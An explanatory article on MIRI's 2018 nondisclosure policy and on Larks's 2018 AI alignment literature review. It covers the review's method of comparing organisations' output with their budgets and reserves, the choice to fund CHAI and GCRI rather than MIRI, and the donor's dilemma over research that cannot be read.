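# Larks's 2018 AI alignment review and MIRI's policy of keeping its research private

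## MIRI's decision in 2018 to stop publishing most of its research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that in 2018 worked mainly on AI alignment, the problem of making advanced AI systems pursue what their designers intend. On 22 November 2018 it announced that it would keep most of its results private from then on. A month later a donor who writes under the name Larks published "2018 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison", the third in a yearly series that judged AI safety organisations by what they had produced for the money they spent. Larks had given to MIRI for years and now had much less of its work to read.

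### MIRI and the people who judged its work

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that has looked at MIRI closely, says the institute spent several years mostly on writing and persuasion, then took its present name and turned to technical research in 2013. Its main programme was agent foundations, mathematical research on how to describe reasoning agents that are part of the world they reason about. Unlike a chess program, which is separate from the board it analyses, an AI system working in the real world is a small part of that world and may have to reason about itself.

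The best-known result of the programme is logical induction. Textbook probability theory has no good way to express that an unproved mathematical conjecture is, say, 90% likely, because it assumes the reasoner already knows everything that follows from the axioms. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) gave an algorithm that assigns such probabilities and refines them over time. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2017) explained the idea as a stock market. Each mathematical statement is a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and the day's price is the reasoner's probability, so 50 cents means 50%. Very roughly, the reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy that risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits against those prices.

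One consequence of that condition is that if statement A implies statement B, a logical inductor must, in the long run, price B at least as high as A. Suppose the market kept pricing A at 60 cents and B at 40. A trader could sell A, buy B and keep the 20-cent difference, since B pays out whenever A does, and could repeat the trade the next day.

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, freely admitted that machine learning researchers do not use any of this. He was excited that MIRI could now write down a theory of how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, which nobody there had been able to do a few years earlier. MIRI calls this kind of progress deconfusion, meaning research that produces clearer concepts rather than working systems.

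Outsiders find it hard to judge the value of clearer concepts. MIRI had 745 contributors in 2017, and presumably few of them could assess the mathematics. Larks started writing reviews in December 2016 to help people in that position. The job, which Larks compared to a securities analyst's, was to read what each organisation had published during the year and compare it with the organisation's budget. In that first review, Larks rated logical induction very highly and argued that MIRI was hard to replace because nobody else would do this research if MIRI did not, a point Larks would return to repeatedly. Larks split that year's main donations between MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, with more going to MIRI.

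In the 2017 edition, Larks found no equally important paper from MIRI, and much of MIRI's newer work had appeared only as posts on a research forum. Larks gave credit only for finished papers, and warned that MIRI might end up doing valuable work that outsiders could not read. Even so, Larks described MIRI as "basically irreplaceable" for anyone who shared its view of the strategic situation, and again gave it a significant donation. The EA Newsletter (2018), which serves the effective altruism movement (people trying to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers), recommended the review to 50,395 subscribers. It also called an earlier edition, probably the one from December 2016, the most upvoted post in the history of the movement's forum.

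Open Philanthropy had much more to spend on evaluating MIRI's research and also found it difficult. In 2016 it selected five results that MIRI considered among its best for review by four technical advisers and eight outside academics, while Daniel Dewey, its programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours on the research agenda. Open Philanthropy concluded that the work as a whole was comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It gave MIRI $500,000, after considering $1.5 million a year for two years. One of the five results, logical induction, was then unpublished, and no outside academic reviewed it, partly because MIRI had asked for confidentiality. MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without a much longer exchange, whether or not it had made real progress, so it is hard to tell from the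 verdict whether it had.

Dewey published his own doubts in 2017. He agreed with MIRI that the existing theories of reasoning were unsatisfying, but he knew of no case in which a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone fix or design a real one. He also noted that few AI researchers had taken up the work, and he thought that training systems on human examples and feedback looked more promising. He estimated a chance of around 10% that a mature version of MIRI's research would help significantly, but he still wanted someone to fund some of it because hardly anyone else would.

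Later that year Open Philanthropy raised its support to $3.75 million over three years. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* attributes the increase mainly to a very positive review of logical induction by one machine learning researcher of outstanding reputation, although Open Philanthropy's advisers on balance still left it sceptical. For both Open Philanthropy and Larks, the strongest evidence in MIRI's favour was therefore mathematics that outsiders could read.

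### The new rule and what it covered

Soares announced the policy in "2018 Update: Our New Research Directions", a post he wrote with other MIRI staff. Under the policy, which MIRI called "nondisclosed-by-default", most of MIRI's results "will remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". MIRI would usually base such a decision on a specific safety benefit it expected from the release. This reversed the usual practice among research groups of publishing unless there is a reason not to. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018), published six days after the post, dated the practice of withholding many results to early 2017.

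The secrecy mostly affected newer projects that grew out of ideas from Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein. One aim was to find new low-level foundations for optimisation, as an alternative to gradient descent, which trains today's neural networks through repeated small corrections. MIRI wanted the alternative to be as broadly applicable but transparent from the start. Another aim was to identify parts of thinking that people could understand as thinking, without returning to the hand-written symbolic AI of earlier decades. The researchers also built software, much of it in the programming language Haskell, to experiment with deeper alignment problems than anyone had previously put into a computer.

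Soares gave no technical details, but he said that these systems would not be sorting cat pictures any time soon, and that for the moment the case for their value rested mostly on abstract argument, with only weak support from demonstrations. Full publication would therefore not have settled the question for a sceptical donor, but it would have let the donor examine and challenge the arguments.

It is a little unclear how far the rule reached beyond these projects. MIRI (2018) tied the policy to the new directions in its appeal to donors that November, whereas MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) described it as covering research overall. MIRI certainly still made some of its agent foundations work public. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski had just published "Embedded Agency", an introduction to the whole programme, and MIRI researchers kept posting smaller results to the AI Alignment Forum, a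 public discussion site.

But the public did see less of MIRI's research. Garrabrant, who led the agent foundations work, had been predicting MIRI's published progress and then scoring it, on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). MIRI scored 5 in 2016 and 2 in 2017 on the problem of how an agent can model a world that contains it, which includes logical induction. For 2018, MIRI reported a 1, though the prediction was 3. Staff warned that the scores did not reflect MIRI's overall progress, because a larger share of the research had stayed private than Garrabrant expected. They also made no predictions for 2019 because they did not know what they would disclose. Outsiders therefore lost both some of the results and a yearly check on MIRI's forecasts.

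### MIRI's reasons

Soares meant to convey what he believed, and did not claim that his reasons would persuade every rational person to adopt the same policy.

The first reason for the decision was urgency. Soares saw artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, as a likely cause of existential catastrophe. He did not know how much time remained, and many at MIRI found the recent pace of machine learning alarming. Explaining research takes time away from doing it. He also thought that some deconfusion insights are out of reach until earlier ones have matured, and that deconfusion tends to come from small groups. Many other people were already trying to win over the wider field, so MIRI would work on the problem directly.

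Soares also did not think outsiders were missing much. He said that people who had read MIRI's papers often misunderstood the motives behind them. He compared MIRI's current research, at best, to Michael Faraday's hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams on electricity and magnetism, whose content James Clerk Maxwell later put into a few equations. Most scientists could safely skip the notes and wait for the equations. The analogy works well for the average machine learning researcher, but less well for the few outsiders who share MIRI's questions, because Maxwell, by Soares's account, got to his equations by reading Faraday. Soares accepted that cutting off such people was a real loss, and invited them to get in touch or apply for a job.

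Soares also argued that secrecy helps researchers think. Many of them knew that an alignment idea might also help capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful rather than safer. If they had to decide whether an idea was safe to share before they could discuss it, they tended to avoid that line of thought altogether. Soares thought the area they were avoiding might contain most of the deep insights MIRI was looking for. MIRI had tried closed retreats and closed rooms, where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside without a slow and irritating approval process, and researchers reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely. Those reports, including Soares's own, are the only direct evidence he offered that secrecy helps research. They describe how the work felt, and he did not compare what open and closed sessions had produced.

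The remaining reason was that clearer concepts might themselves speed up capabilities research. Soares explained this danger by contrasting two mathematical discoveries. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds. Given a number between 4 and 9, it returns a square root between 2 and 3, so the user always knows how large the error could be. It makes no computation faster, so its inventor can publish it without worry. Probability theory cannot classify a picture of a cat, and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it, yet it was central to how people discovered machine learning. Soares thought MIRI should spread a theory of alignment as widely as possible if it resembled interval arithmetic, but that the benefit of wide release was much less clear if it resembled probability theory. He saw no reliable way to tell in advance which kind of insight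 MIRI had, and concluded that it should hold results back, possibly for a very long time.

This is in some tension with the argument from haste. If AGI is close, speed matters most, but MIRI's concepts have little time to feed into anyone's capabilities research. If AGI is decades away, that risk becomes a serious worry and speed matters less. Soares acknowledged the risk under longer timelines. MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon. Holding back a finding also let MIRI decide later whether to share it with the public, or only with other safety groups that kept their own work closed.

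### The costs MIRI conceded

Soares listed five drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, and would have fewer chances to try working with them. Researchers elsewhere would not benefit from its insights, and it would get less criticism and fewer ideas from them. Secrecy would also reduce goodwill and complicate logistics. Fundraising would suffer because it would be "harder for prospective donors to know whether our work is worth supporting". He expected MIRI to make up some of the loss in recruitment, partly through workshops for programmers, and he was not very worried about slowing down outside researchers. He thought MIRI would probably feel the full effect of the other drawbacks, including the difficulty for donors.

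For a donor, two of these drawbacks reinforce each other. If fewer outside researchers see MIRI's work, fewer can vouch for it, and one such researcher had swayed Open Philanthropy towards making its 2017 grant.

Soares said MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier because of these costs, but that it no longer saw outreach as its particular strength and was less constrained by money. MIRI's accounts support the point about money. It raised about $5.8 million in 2017, more than two and a half times the previous year's total, with about 42% of it in cryptocurrency during that year's boom. In its December 2017 fundraiser, MIRI (2017) suggested that long-time supporters might want to consider other projects that year because its finances were healthy. By November 2018 it had reserves for about a year and a half at its planned 2019 budget of $4.8 million. It still wanted small donors, though,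 and opened its next fundraiser within days of the announcement. The main target was $500,000, and by January, 345 people had given $946,981.

The policy drew some attention outside the field. According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), MIRI was the first prominent research organisation to stop openly publishing all its findings. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios that the step was useful, if only because others could learn from the consequences.

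Bensinger (2018), *On MIRI's new research directions*, linked to the announcement on LessWrong, a discussion site where many of MIRI's supporters gathered. The post drew twelve comments, most of them sympathetic. Ben Pace thought the policy very bad for building the field but sensible for a group that cared only about research progress. David Manheim recognised the strain of separating private thoughts from public talk, because people in biosecurity also avoid discussing the threats they are trying to prevent. Donald Hobson worried about future recruits, who learn by reading what MIRI puts online, and suggested posting rough fragments of research once MIRI was confident they were safe. TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on related problems, expected to find it frustrating to duplicate insights MIRI already had, but granted that the policy might be worth it. No commenter asked how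 donors should judge MIRI under the new policy.

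## How the December 2018 review compared organisations, and which it chose to fund

MIRI was one of eighteen organisations in the 2018 review. Larks again compared each group's published work with its budget, and included papers from December 2017 that had come out too late for the previous edition. This comparison gives a rough idea of what past donations achieved on average, but a donor would rather know what the next donation will achieve. That depends on room for more funding, meaning how much useful work an organisation could add with further donations. Larks had no direct measure of this, but estimated how long each group could keep operating on its existing funds, and treated a short time as a sign of urgency.

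### Reading and judging the papers

As far as Larks knew, nobody else was writing this kind of review for donors. The nearest academic equivalent was *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018), which had appeared that May and gave newcomers an accessible, up-to-date set of references. It listed the safety problems that researchers had identified and surveyed recent attempts to solve them. Larks welcomed it and thought its one-sentence descriptions of many papers would help new researchers, but found little engagement with the papers' arguments.

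Larks gave no scores, but wrote a paragraph or so on each paper and called the best ones "excellent". One of these was *AI Safety via Debate*, by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, about how to supervise an AI system that knows far more than its supervisor. They proposed training two such systems to argue against each other in front of a weaker judge whom people trust, such as a human. Each system tries to win, so each has a reason to expose the other's falsehoods in terms the judge can follow. Larks compared this to a trial in which two brilliant legal teams argue before an ordinary jury, and wrote that if refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly, the honest system wins and both should learn not to lie. Larks called the idea very clever, but did not ask how often that condition would hold.

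Another "excellent" paper came from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Many researchers hope that AI systems can learn what people want by watching what they do, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot reveal what people want if they may be irrational in unknown ways. For example, a man who always loses at chess may be a bad player trying to win or a good player trying to lose. Choosing the simplest explanation does not help, because the simplest ones are almost certainly absurd, such as that he wants whatever he does.

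Larks thought the basic point was trivial, but admitted not having realised how much trouble it causes for inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann suggested building in some assumptions about people, such as when to believe what they say. Larks objected that speaking is also behaviour, so some of the same ambiguity seems to return.

Larks occasionally had firmer evidence. DeepMind's safety team had released *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test environments for checking whether a learning algorithm avoids known kinds of unsafe behaviour. Larks hoped that machine learning papers would one day routinely report results on these tests, and checked the papers that had cited the work over the following year. Only one of them had used the environments, as had a forum post by Alex Turner. Larks still called *AI Safety Gridworlds* excellent.

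Larks's published verdicts are probably kinder than the private ones. Larks believed that the field's growth had brought in a lot of weak work that peer review was failing to filter out, citing the many papers that propose only to use machine learning to learn ethics. But Larks disliked acting alone and mostly followed the scientific custom of ignoring bad papers, so the absence of criticism does not imply approval. Larks also generally had not checked the proofs, and took the researchers' word for their simulations.

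*Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review*, a response to a later edition, argues that reading papers and judging their quality is better than using a simple measure such as counting them. But it objects that the conclusions depend entirely on what makes alignment research valuable, and that even years later it is extremely hard to say which papers from 2012 advanced the field. This objection seems right, and it applies equally to the 2018 edition. Larks explained the reasons for liking each paper, so a reader can at least dispute those reasons one at a time.

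The review's coverage was also incomplete. Larks found papers through organisations' websites, citations, Google Scholar, Rohin Shah's weekly *AI Alignment Newsletter* and luck. One commenter asked why the review left out Distill, an online machine learning journal known for its work on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside neural networks. Larks replied that there was no principled reason, but that the subject was not really Larks's field and time had run out, especially for work produced outside organisations that take donations. Most of Distill's contributors seemed to work at Google, which doesn't need small donors, so the omission probably did not change any donation, though it matters more to readers using the review as a survey of the field.

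### Larks's assumptions

Larks gave credit for papers and mostly ignored outreach, partly because interest in AI safety had grown a lot that year but nobody could say whose outreach was responsible. Larks also believed that interesting problems attract researchers, and that solving those problems brings prestige, which attracts more researchers, so good technical papers also serve as outreach. Larks put less value on papers about overall strategy because fewer of them were changing Larks's mind than in earlier years.

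Larks distrusted policy campaigning for a related reason. Governments usually consult outside experts on technical policy, so Larks expected no useful regulation of AI until leading machine learning researchers agreed it was needed. Campaigning before then could make those researchers see safety as something hostile outsiders were imposing on them. The only case Larks could think of where scientists were fairly happy with strict safety rules was nuclear power, where many of the people who first raised concerns were scientists. Larks concluded that taking AI policy to the general public probably does more harm than good.

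These assumptions put the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge at a disadvantage, since it studies many threats to humanity and spends much of its time on strategy and policy. Its executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, thanked Larks in the comments and listed fourteen more publications from the period, none of which the review had covered. He labelled only two as being about AI, and several others concerned biodiversity or farming, so the additions would probably not have changed a verdict about AI risk.

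His other example fits the method less well. A paper by Natalie Jones and colleagues recommended ways for the British parliament to represent future generations, and CSER then helped Jones and a team of students set up an all-party parliamentary group on the subject. Larks noticed that the recommendation had produced results, but his method credits the paper and not the parliamentary group, which is a serious omission for anyone who thinks policy work can succeed.

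Judging by past output also favours older organisations. Larks defended this by arguing that people who know a new group personally should fund it first, and that strangers should donate once it has a record they can check, much as a start-up relies on a few informed investors before it sells shares to the public. Larks did not know some of these groups personally but had friends at MIRI, FHI, CSER, OpenAI and several others, and told readers who worried about bias to give extra weight to the other organisations.

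Larks also had a mild preference for groups outside the San Francisco Bay Area, which is expensive, already favoured by funders and, in Larks's view, politically and socially dysfunctional. The researcher Owain Evans later asked whether five years of watching these groups had changed Larks's view, though Evans thought the preference was probably a small consideration. In their exchange, Larks doubted that anyone could test such a preference statistically, since there are few organisations and the data are messy (*All of Larks's Comments + Replies*). The preference did not decide the 2018 donations, because one of the two organisations Larks chose is in Berkeley.

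Larks excluded work on driverless cars, unemployment and algorithmic bias unless it bore directly on AGI safety. Larks also attributed most discussion of bias to writers annoyed that systems learn from data instead of from the writers' own moral views. A commenter called Joshua objected to the tone, and another commenter asked for even a rough estimate showing that the problem was large and tractable enough for this community to take on. Joshua replied that it might well not be, but that Larks seemed to be saying bias was no problem at all, and that this was wrong. To exclude this work, Larks only needed to claim that it does little for AGI safety. The remark about people's motives did not support that claim, and Larks offered hardly any evidence for the remark.

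### Reserves as a measure of urgency

The review discounted funding requests from organisations that already had enough money for more than a year. Charities like to hold reserves so they can survive a bad year, but Larks thought donors should want those reserves to be fairly small, partly because money in the bank isn't paying for research, and partly because a charity that doesn't need its donors can stop listening to them.

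Larks calculated reserves, in years, like this:

reserves = (cash and grants) / (2019 budget − committed annual funding)

The denominator is the amount the organisation must raise each year beyond what funders have already committed. If a group has $500,000 in the bank and plans to spend $1 million a year, its savings will last half a year. If a funder has also promised it $500,000 a year, it only has to raise the other $500,000, so its savings will last a full year. A multi-year grant can be added to the numerator or subtracted from the denominator, but not both.

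AI Impacts, a small Berkeley group that studies when and how advanced AI might arrive, had just over $400,000 and planned to spend about $360,000 in 2019. With no committed funding to subtract, its money would last about 1.1 years. In 2018 it had spent only $90,000, and at that rate the same money would have lasted more than four years. Plans to expand therefore make an organisation's need for funding look more urgent.

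The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small and scattered group led by Seth Baum, had about $280,000. That would last 0.56 years, or nearly seven months, at the annual budget of about $500,000 it wanted to reach. A single recent gift provided $250,000 of the money. Without it, GCRI would have had $30,000, enough for about three weeks. Larks wondered whether counting the gift was fair, because it arrived after some other organisations had reported their finances. Many donors give in December, so groups that report later look better off. Larks still concluded that GCRI was shorter of money than most, although its part-time staff meant that it could cut costs and was in no danger of closing.

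The table gives the figures Larks published and the two calculations above. The last column shows each organisation's spending according to the next year's edition.

| Organisation | Main work | Planned 2019 budget | Reserves | Later reported spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Mathematical alignment research | $4.8m | 1.5 years | $6.0m |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | Machine learning research on human preferences | about $3m | about 2 years | $2.0m |
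| CSER | Many existential risks | about $1m | about 1.25 years | £801,000 (2018–19) |
| GCRI | Many catastrophic risks | about $500,000 | 0.56 years (0.06 without the gift) | $250,000 |
| Global Priorities Institute (GPI) | Philosophy of how to do good | about $1.5m | not given | £600,000 (2018–19) |
| Ought | Breaking hard questions into simple steps | about $1m | about 0.5 years | $1.0m |
| AI Impacts | Forecasting and strategy | about $360,000 | 1.1 years | $316,398 |
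| Effective Altruism Foundation / Foundational Research Institute (EAF/FRI) | Preventing futures with great suffering | $925,000 | about 1.5 years | $1.125m |

FHI is missing because it did not answer Larks's emails about donations. Open Philanthropy had given it $13.4 million over three years, largely for AI safety, and Larks thought the accompanying write-up had too little detail to help other donors.

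Larks was right to call the reserve figures only suggestive, because the organisations' later spending differed from their plans. MIRI spent a quarter more than planned, and CHAI spent a third less. GCRI spent half its target, so its $280,000 reserve would have lasted more than a year.

One commenter objected to the one-year limit on reserves, arguing that a charity that raises most of its money once a year and holds twelve months of reserves will be close to bankruptcy just before every fundraiser. With eighteen months, it would have half a year to recover if the fundraiser went badly. Larks replied that a group with a year's money at the start of December could raise nothing for twelve months and still be operating when donors came back. But Larks then conceded that this was unfair, because it meant holding back as a donor of last resort while other December donors gave, and agreed that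 eighteen months was more reasonable. The next edition used that figure. By the eighteen-month standard, MIRI and EAF/FRI no longer had too much money, but CHAI still did.

### Where the money went

Larks described the final choice as a subjective weighing of output against resources, having "once again failed to reduce charity selection to a science". Larks wrote this part in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so that readers could decide for themselves first. Anyone could decode it in seconds. Larks did not say how much each organisation would receive.

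Larks donated to CHAI, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded in Berkeley. Larks was reviewing it in detail for the first time and admired the quality and quantity of its research. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, for example, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues had an AI system ask its designer questions chosen to reduce its uncertainty about what the designer wanted. Designers usually specify a goal once and hope it is right. Larks also thought CHAI had more room for funding than FHI.

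Larks counted large reserves against MIRI, which had a year and a half, though the main reason for not funding it was its secrecy. CHAI had the longest reserves in the table, at about two years, and Larks did not explain why these didn't count against it. The most likely explanation is that Larks used reserves to choose between organisations whose work looked about equally good, and let strong published work outweigh them.

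The other donation went to GCRI, which Larks had also supported before. Larks compared it with CSER, since both cover many risks and mostly write about strategy. GCRI had spent about $140,000 in 2018 and CSER's budget was about $1 million, yet Larks could not say that CSER had produced more overall. This is the review's clearest example of comparing organisations by output per dollar. The donation is a little surprising, because Larks had marked down strategy papers in general and also criticised one of GCRI's. That paper compared two thinkers' views of AI risk by assigning a probability to each thinker being right, and Larks suspected that the result just restated the authors' own opinion.

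Larks had other grounds for caution. Small groups often become less productive as they grow, because their early success may owe a lot to the founder. Adam Gleave, who had won a lottery for the right to allocate a pool of other donors' money, had given some of it to GCRI but advised it to aim for quality over quantity. Larks said that confidential information from GCRI may also have affected the conclusion, so readers could not fully check it against public evidence. The planned expansion did not go smoothly. A year later Larks found that GCRI's output had fallen, though possibly only because of when papers came out, and decided to donate again anyway.

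AI Impacts was in a similar position but planned to grow by hiring new people, whereas GCRI wanted to move its part-time researchers to full-time. Larks thought GCRI's plan was less risky, and that AI Impacts already had enough money to try its own.

FHI and GPI did very good work, but Oxford University required them to have the money for a researcher's whole contract before hiring, and contracts at GPI ran for four or five years. If a researcher costs $100,000 a year, donors have to provide $400,000 or more before the work begins, and most of it sits unused for years. Larks thought this made research there considerably more expensive to fund, but noted that hiring in the Bay Area is not cheap either.

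The decision on Ought was the closest. Ought was testing whether people, and eventually machines, could answer hard questions by splitting them into small parts that others solve separately. Larks thought it very valuable but judged that it needed money slightly less than some other groups. However, Ought had only half a year of reserves, which by Larks's own measure gave it a stronger claim than CHAI. It had applied to Open Philanthropy for another grant, which may have reassured Larks, although Ought expected to have room for more funding even if the application succeeded.

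Larks thought EAF/FRI had done some very interesting research but had enough money. Larks was also more worried about EAF/FRI taking risky action on its own than about other groups doing so. Some people there had leaned towards negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering matters, which Larks considered absurd and possibly dangerous. Kaj Sotala, who worked at FRI, replied that many of his colleagues rejected that view and that he had moved away from it himself. He said they tried to discourage anyone who shared their concern with suffering from acting recklessly.

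DeepMind, OpenAI and the Australian National University had produced good work, but Larks did not think small donors could make much difference to them or to Google Brain. Larks had not found time to evaluate the Foresight Institute and thought Median Group and Convergence Analysis were too new to judge. The Future of Life Institute mainly passed money on to others, and Larks preferred to choose recipients directly.

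The review no longer includes an assessment of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which helps university research groups with practical matters such as hiring. After publication, the initiative asked Larks to remove its section. Larks reluctantly agreed as a professional courtesy, withdrew any suggestion that the initiative might be a good place to donate, and left a note in the section's place. Readers can at least see from the note that something is missing, but the removal shows that a group could have its assessment taken down by asking.

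Larks also planned to start paying individual researchers for useful work they had already done. Larks disliked a system in which people either had a job in the field or did not, and in which donors paid in advance for uncertain results. Researchers would not have to fill in an application form or meet any condition except having produced good work. This greatly reduces the donor's risk of paying for nothing, but researchers have to support themselves until the work is finished, with no promise that Larks will like it.

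## What a donor should do about secret research

In the 2018 review, Larks argued that openness about how to build more powerful AI does harm, and gave no credit to programmes for "democratising" AI. Larks thought openness was clearly the best strategy for most safety research. The exception was safety research that might also help someone build more powerful systems, or that was otherwise an information hazard (true information whose spread could cause harm). Larks thought researchers should not publish such work, but donors would then have to decide whether to fund research they could not read.

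### The dilemma

Larks's argument has three premises:

1. Some useful safety research is dangerous to publish.
2. Researchers need money, so they tend to do what donors reward.
3. Donors cannot judge work they cannot read, and anyone can claim to be doing important secret work.

Donors who refuse to fund unpublished research are in effect offering to pay researchers to reveal information hazards, but funding it on trust would make the same money available to charlatans.

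Larks took both problems seriously. MIRI seemed to be in exactly the position where one would expect to need extreme secrecy. Without it, careful researchers might avoid risky topics, much as people in business no longer put anything sensitive in an email. Soares had made a similar argument about his own staff. If saving the world required secret research, somebody would have to do it, and Larks was not sure that anyone else was much better suited than MIRI.

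The pressure to publish depends on how many donors refuse to give. Hundreds of people gave to MIRI's fundraiser that winter, so Larks alone could hardly have forced MIRI to reveal anything. But Larks was writing for other donors, and had to consider what would happen if many of them followed the same rule. Other organisations would probably raise the same problem. Axios pointed out that OpenAI, in its charter, already expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its traditional publishing.

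### What a donor can learn from silence

Larks wrote that MIRI had published "essentially nothing" for 2018. The exceptions were "Embedded Agency", a few other blog posts, and papers that MIRI researchers had written with people elsewhere. The other posts included a debate between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano about Christiano's approach to alignment and an illustrated explanation of some results about logical induction. A year earlier, Larks had understood that MIRI's secret research would largely be in addition to its existing programmes, but now nearly all of those programmes seemed to be secret.

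MIRI gave an innocent explanation for its secrecy, that some of its results might be dangerous. Larks listed other possible explanations. MIRI might have failed to produce anything publishable. Its researchers might be fooling themselves into thinking they had exciting secrets because it was fun to think so. Or they might be doing something bad and not want to get caught. Larks did not accuse MIRI of any of these, but did not see how a donor could rule them out.

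In the 2019 edition, Larks added that MIRI's researchers seemed intelligent, which suggested that they at least believed their work was important. But Larks also thought that many talented, reclusive teams in history had spent years on pointless work, though the review named none. Self-deception is probably the hardest of these explanations to rule out, because a researcher who sincerely believes in a worthless project will pass any test of honesty.

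A made-up example shows why a donor can learn so little from a group's silence when secrecy is its policy. Suppose that 60 of 100 research groups are making real progress and 40 are getting nowhere. If publishing is normal, perhaps 54 of the successful groups and 8 of the unsuccessful ones publish something in a given year. That leaves 38 silent groups, only 6 of them successful, so a donor should give a silent group about a 16% chance of being successful. Now suppose all 100 groups adopt a policy of keeping their results private. Every group is then silent, so the donor should give a silent group a 60% chance, the same as before learning that it was silent.

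MIRI did allow the release of a result if it expected a specific safety benefit, but this changes the example only slightly. If 6 of the 60 successful groups release something, 54 of the 94 groups that release nothing are successful, or about 57%.

A donor could learn more from the decision to adopt the policy. A group without results has an extra reason to keep its research private. Suppose 60 of 100 groups are successful, and a third of those adopt secrecy, along with half of the unsuccessful ones. The secretive groups would then include 20 of each, and the donor's estimate that a secretive group is successful should fall from 60% to 50%. A donor considering MIRI would want to know whether it had withheld research even when it had results to show. Larks knew of at least one case, from 2010, in which MIRI had decided not to publish something for similar reasons. As far as Larks knew, MIRI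 had never released it, and had perhaps forgotten about it. This is some evidence that the new policy was not just an excuse, but it also suggests that MIRI can lose track of what it withholds.

The donor therefore has to rely mostly on the trust the group has already earned. In *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter accepted MIRI's silence because MIRI had explained its reasons in detail and had done good research before. The commenter was sceptical of people who published nothing and had no such record, especially if they were receiving grants. This seems reasonable, but it favours established groups even more than Larks's usual method does, and the trust gets harder to justify as the published work gets older.

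Larks also thought secrecy harmed the field as a whole. If researchers hide their best work, the field looks unproductive to talented people who are thinking of joining it. This mattered a great deal to Larks, who counted on good papers to attract such people.

### Three possible solutions

Larks considered three ways in which a donor might support secret research without simply taking the researchers' word for it.

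One was for the researchers to be "impeccably deontologically moral people, whose moral code you understand and trust". Deontological ethics judges actions by rules, such as a rule against lying, and not only by their results. Larks did not explain why this was needed, but the reason is probably that someone who judges only by results, and believes humanity's survival is at stake, might think it right to mislead a donor. Larks did not believe MIRI's researchers met this standard, but said the same of many other organisations and did not mean it as a criticism of MIRI in particular.

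The review gave no evidence for this judgement. Larks knew MIRI well, having been a summer fellow there under its old name, and still had friends on the staff, but readers could not check an opinion based on personal acquaintance. Even if the researchers were perfectly honest, they could still be wrong about the value of their work.

Another solution was for major donors to become insiders, read the secret research and confirm that it was worth supporting. If MIRI also wanted small donations, the large donors could vouch for it. Otherwise, it could stop asking for them. Larks had seen no sign of such an arrangement, and joked that if one existed, MIRI's success in hiding it was perhaps a reassuring sign that it could keep secrets.

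This was the most promising of the three solutions because it was the only one in which someone outside MIRI would examine the research itself. It could expose an honest failure as well as a fraud. But MIRI would have to share its private research with more people who could understand it. Even after a great deal of effort, Open Philanthropy's 2016 review left it unclear whether MIRI was making progress. Small donors would also have to trust the large donor's judgement, and a large donor that has already given millions may be reluctant to report that the money was wasted. Larks could not use this solution in December 2018 because no donor had publicly vouched for the private work. Large donors made further decisions about MIRI later.

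Finally, Larks asked, but did not explore, whether MIRI's employees might leak any wrongdoing without leaking the dangerous information. This would require employees loyal enough to protect the research but not so loyal to the organisation that they would hide its wrongdoing. Donors would also have trouble telling whether a lack of leaks meant that nothing was wrong or that nobody was willing to talk. If the project were merely failing, employees would have no wrongdoing to report.

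Employees would also need to know what their colleagues were doing. According to a former MIRI researcher, staff had to go through an executive because MIRI considered even the existence of some projects too dangerous to mention. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher whom MIRI funded but did not employ, later called this very extreme. If the account is right, some of the people best placed to notice a problem with a project might not have known it existed.

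### The decision not to fund MIRI

Larks had donated to MIRI for years and credited it with "highly non-replaceable and groundbreaking work", but concluded that it was impossible to give "in good faith" that year because of the lack of disclosure. MIRI had been generous with its time in trying to explain its work to Larks, but these conversations were evidently not enough. Larks decided not to donate even though the Double Up Drive was offering to match donations to MIRI. Larks was usually suspicious of matching schemes, but this one seemed, at least on its face, to add money that MIRI would not otherwise receive.

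Confidential information from GCRI may have influenced Larks's decision to fund it, so confidentiality was not always a barrier. But GCRI also had a substantial public record from the same year, and MIRI had very little.

Larks's other reason for not donating to MIRI was that it had large reserves and a larger budget than any other organisation in the review, except perhaps FHI. This argument is weaker than it looks because, by the review's own measure of urgency, MIRI needed money more than CHAI, which received a donation. CHAI had about two years of reserves to MIRI's 1.5.

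Larks may have been thinking of dollars instead of years. Multiplying each group's reserves in years by its planned budget gives roughly $7.2 million for MIRI and $6 million for CHAI. But MIRI also had more people to pay, and Larks had chosen to measure reserves in years to compare groups of different sizes. The two figures may also not be fully comparable, since one came from MIRI and the other was Larks's estimate from CHAI's detailed accounts. At the rates the two groups actually spent in 2019, the same sums would have lasted MIRI about 1.2 years and CHAI about three, which makes the comparison look worse for Larks's argument.

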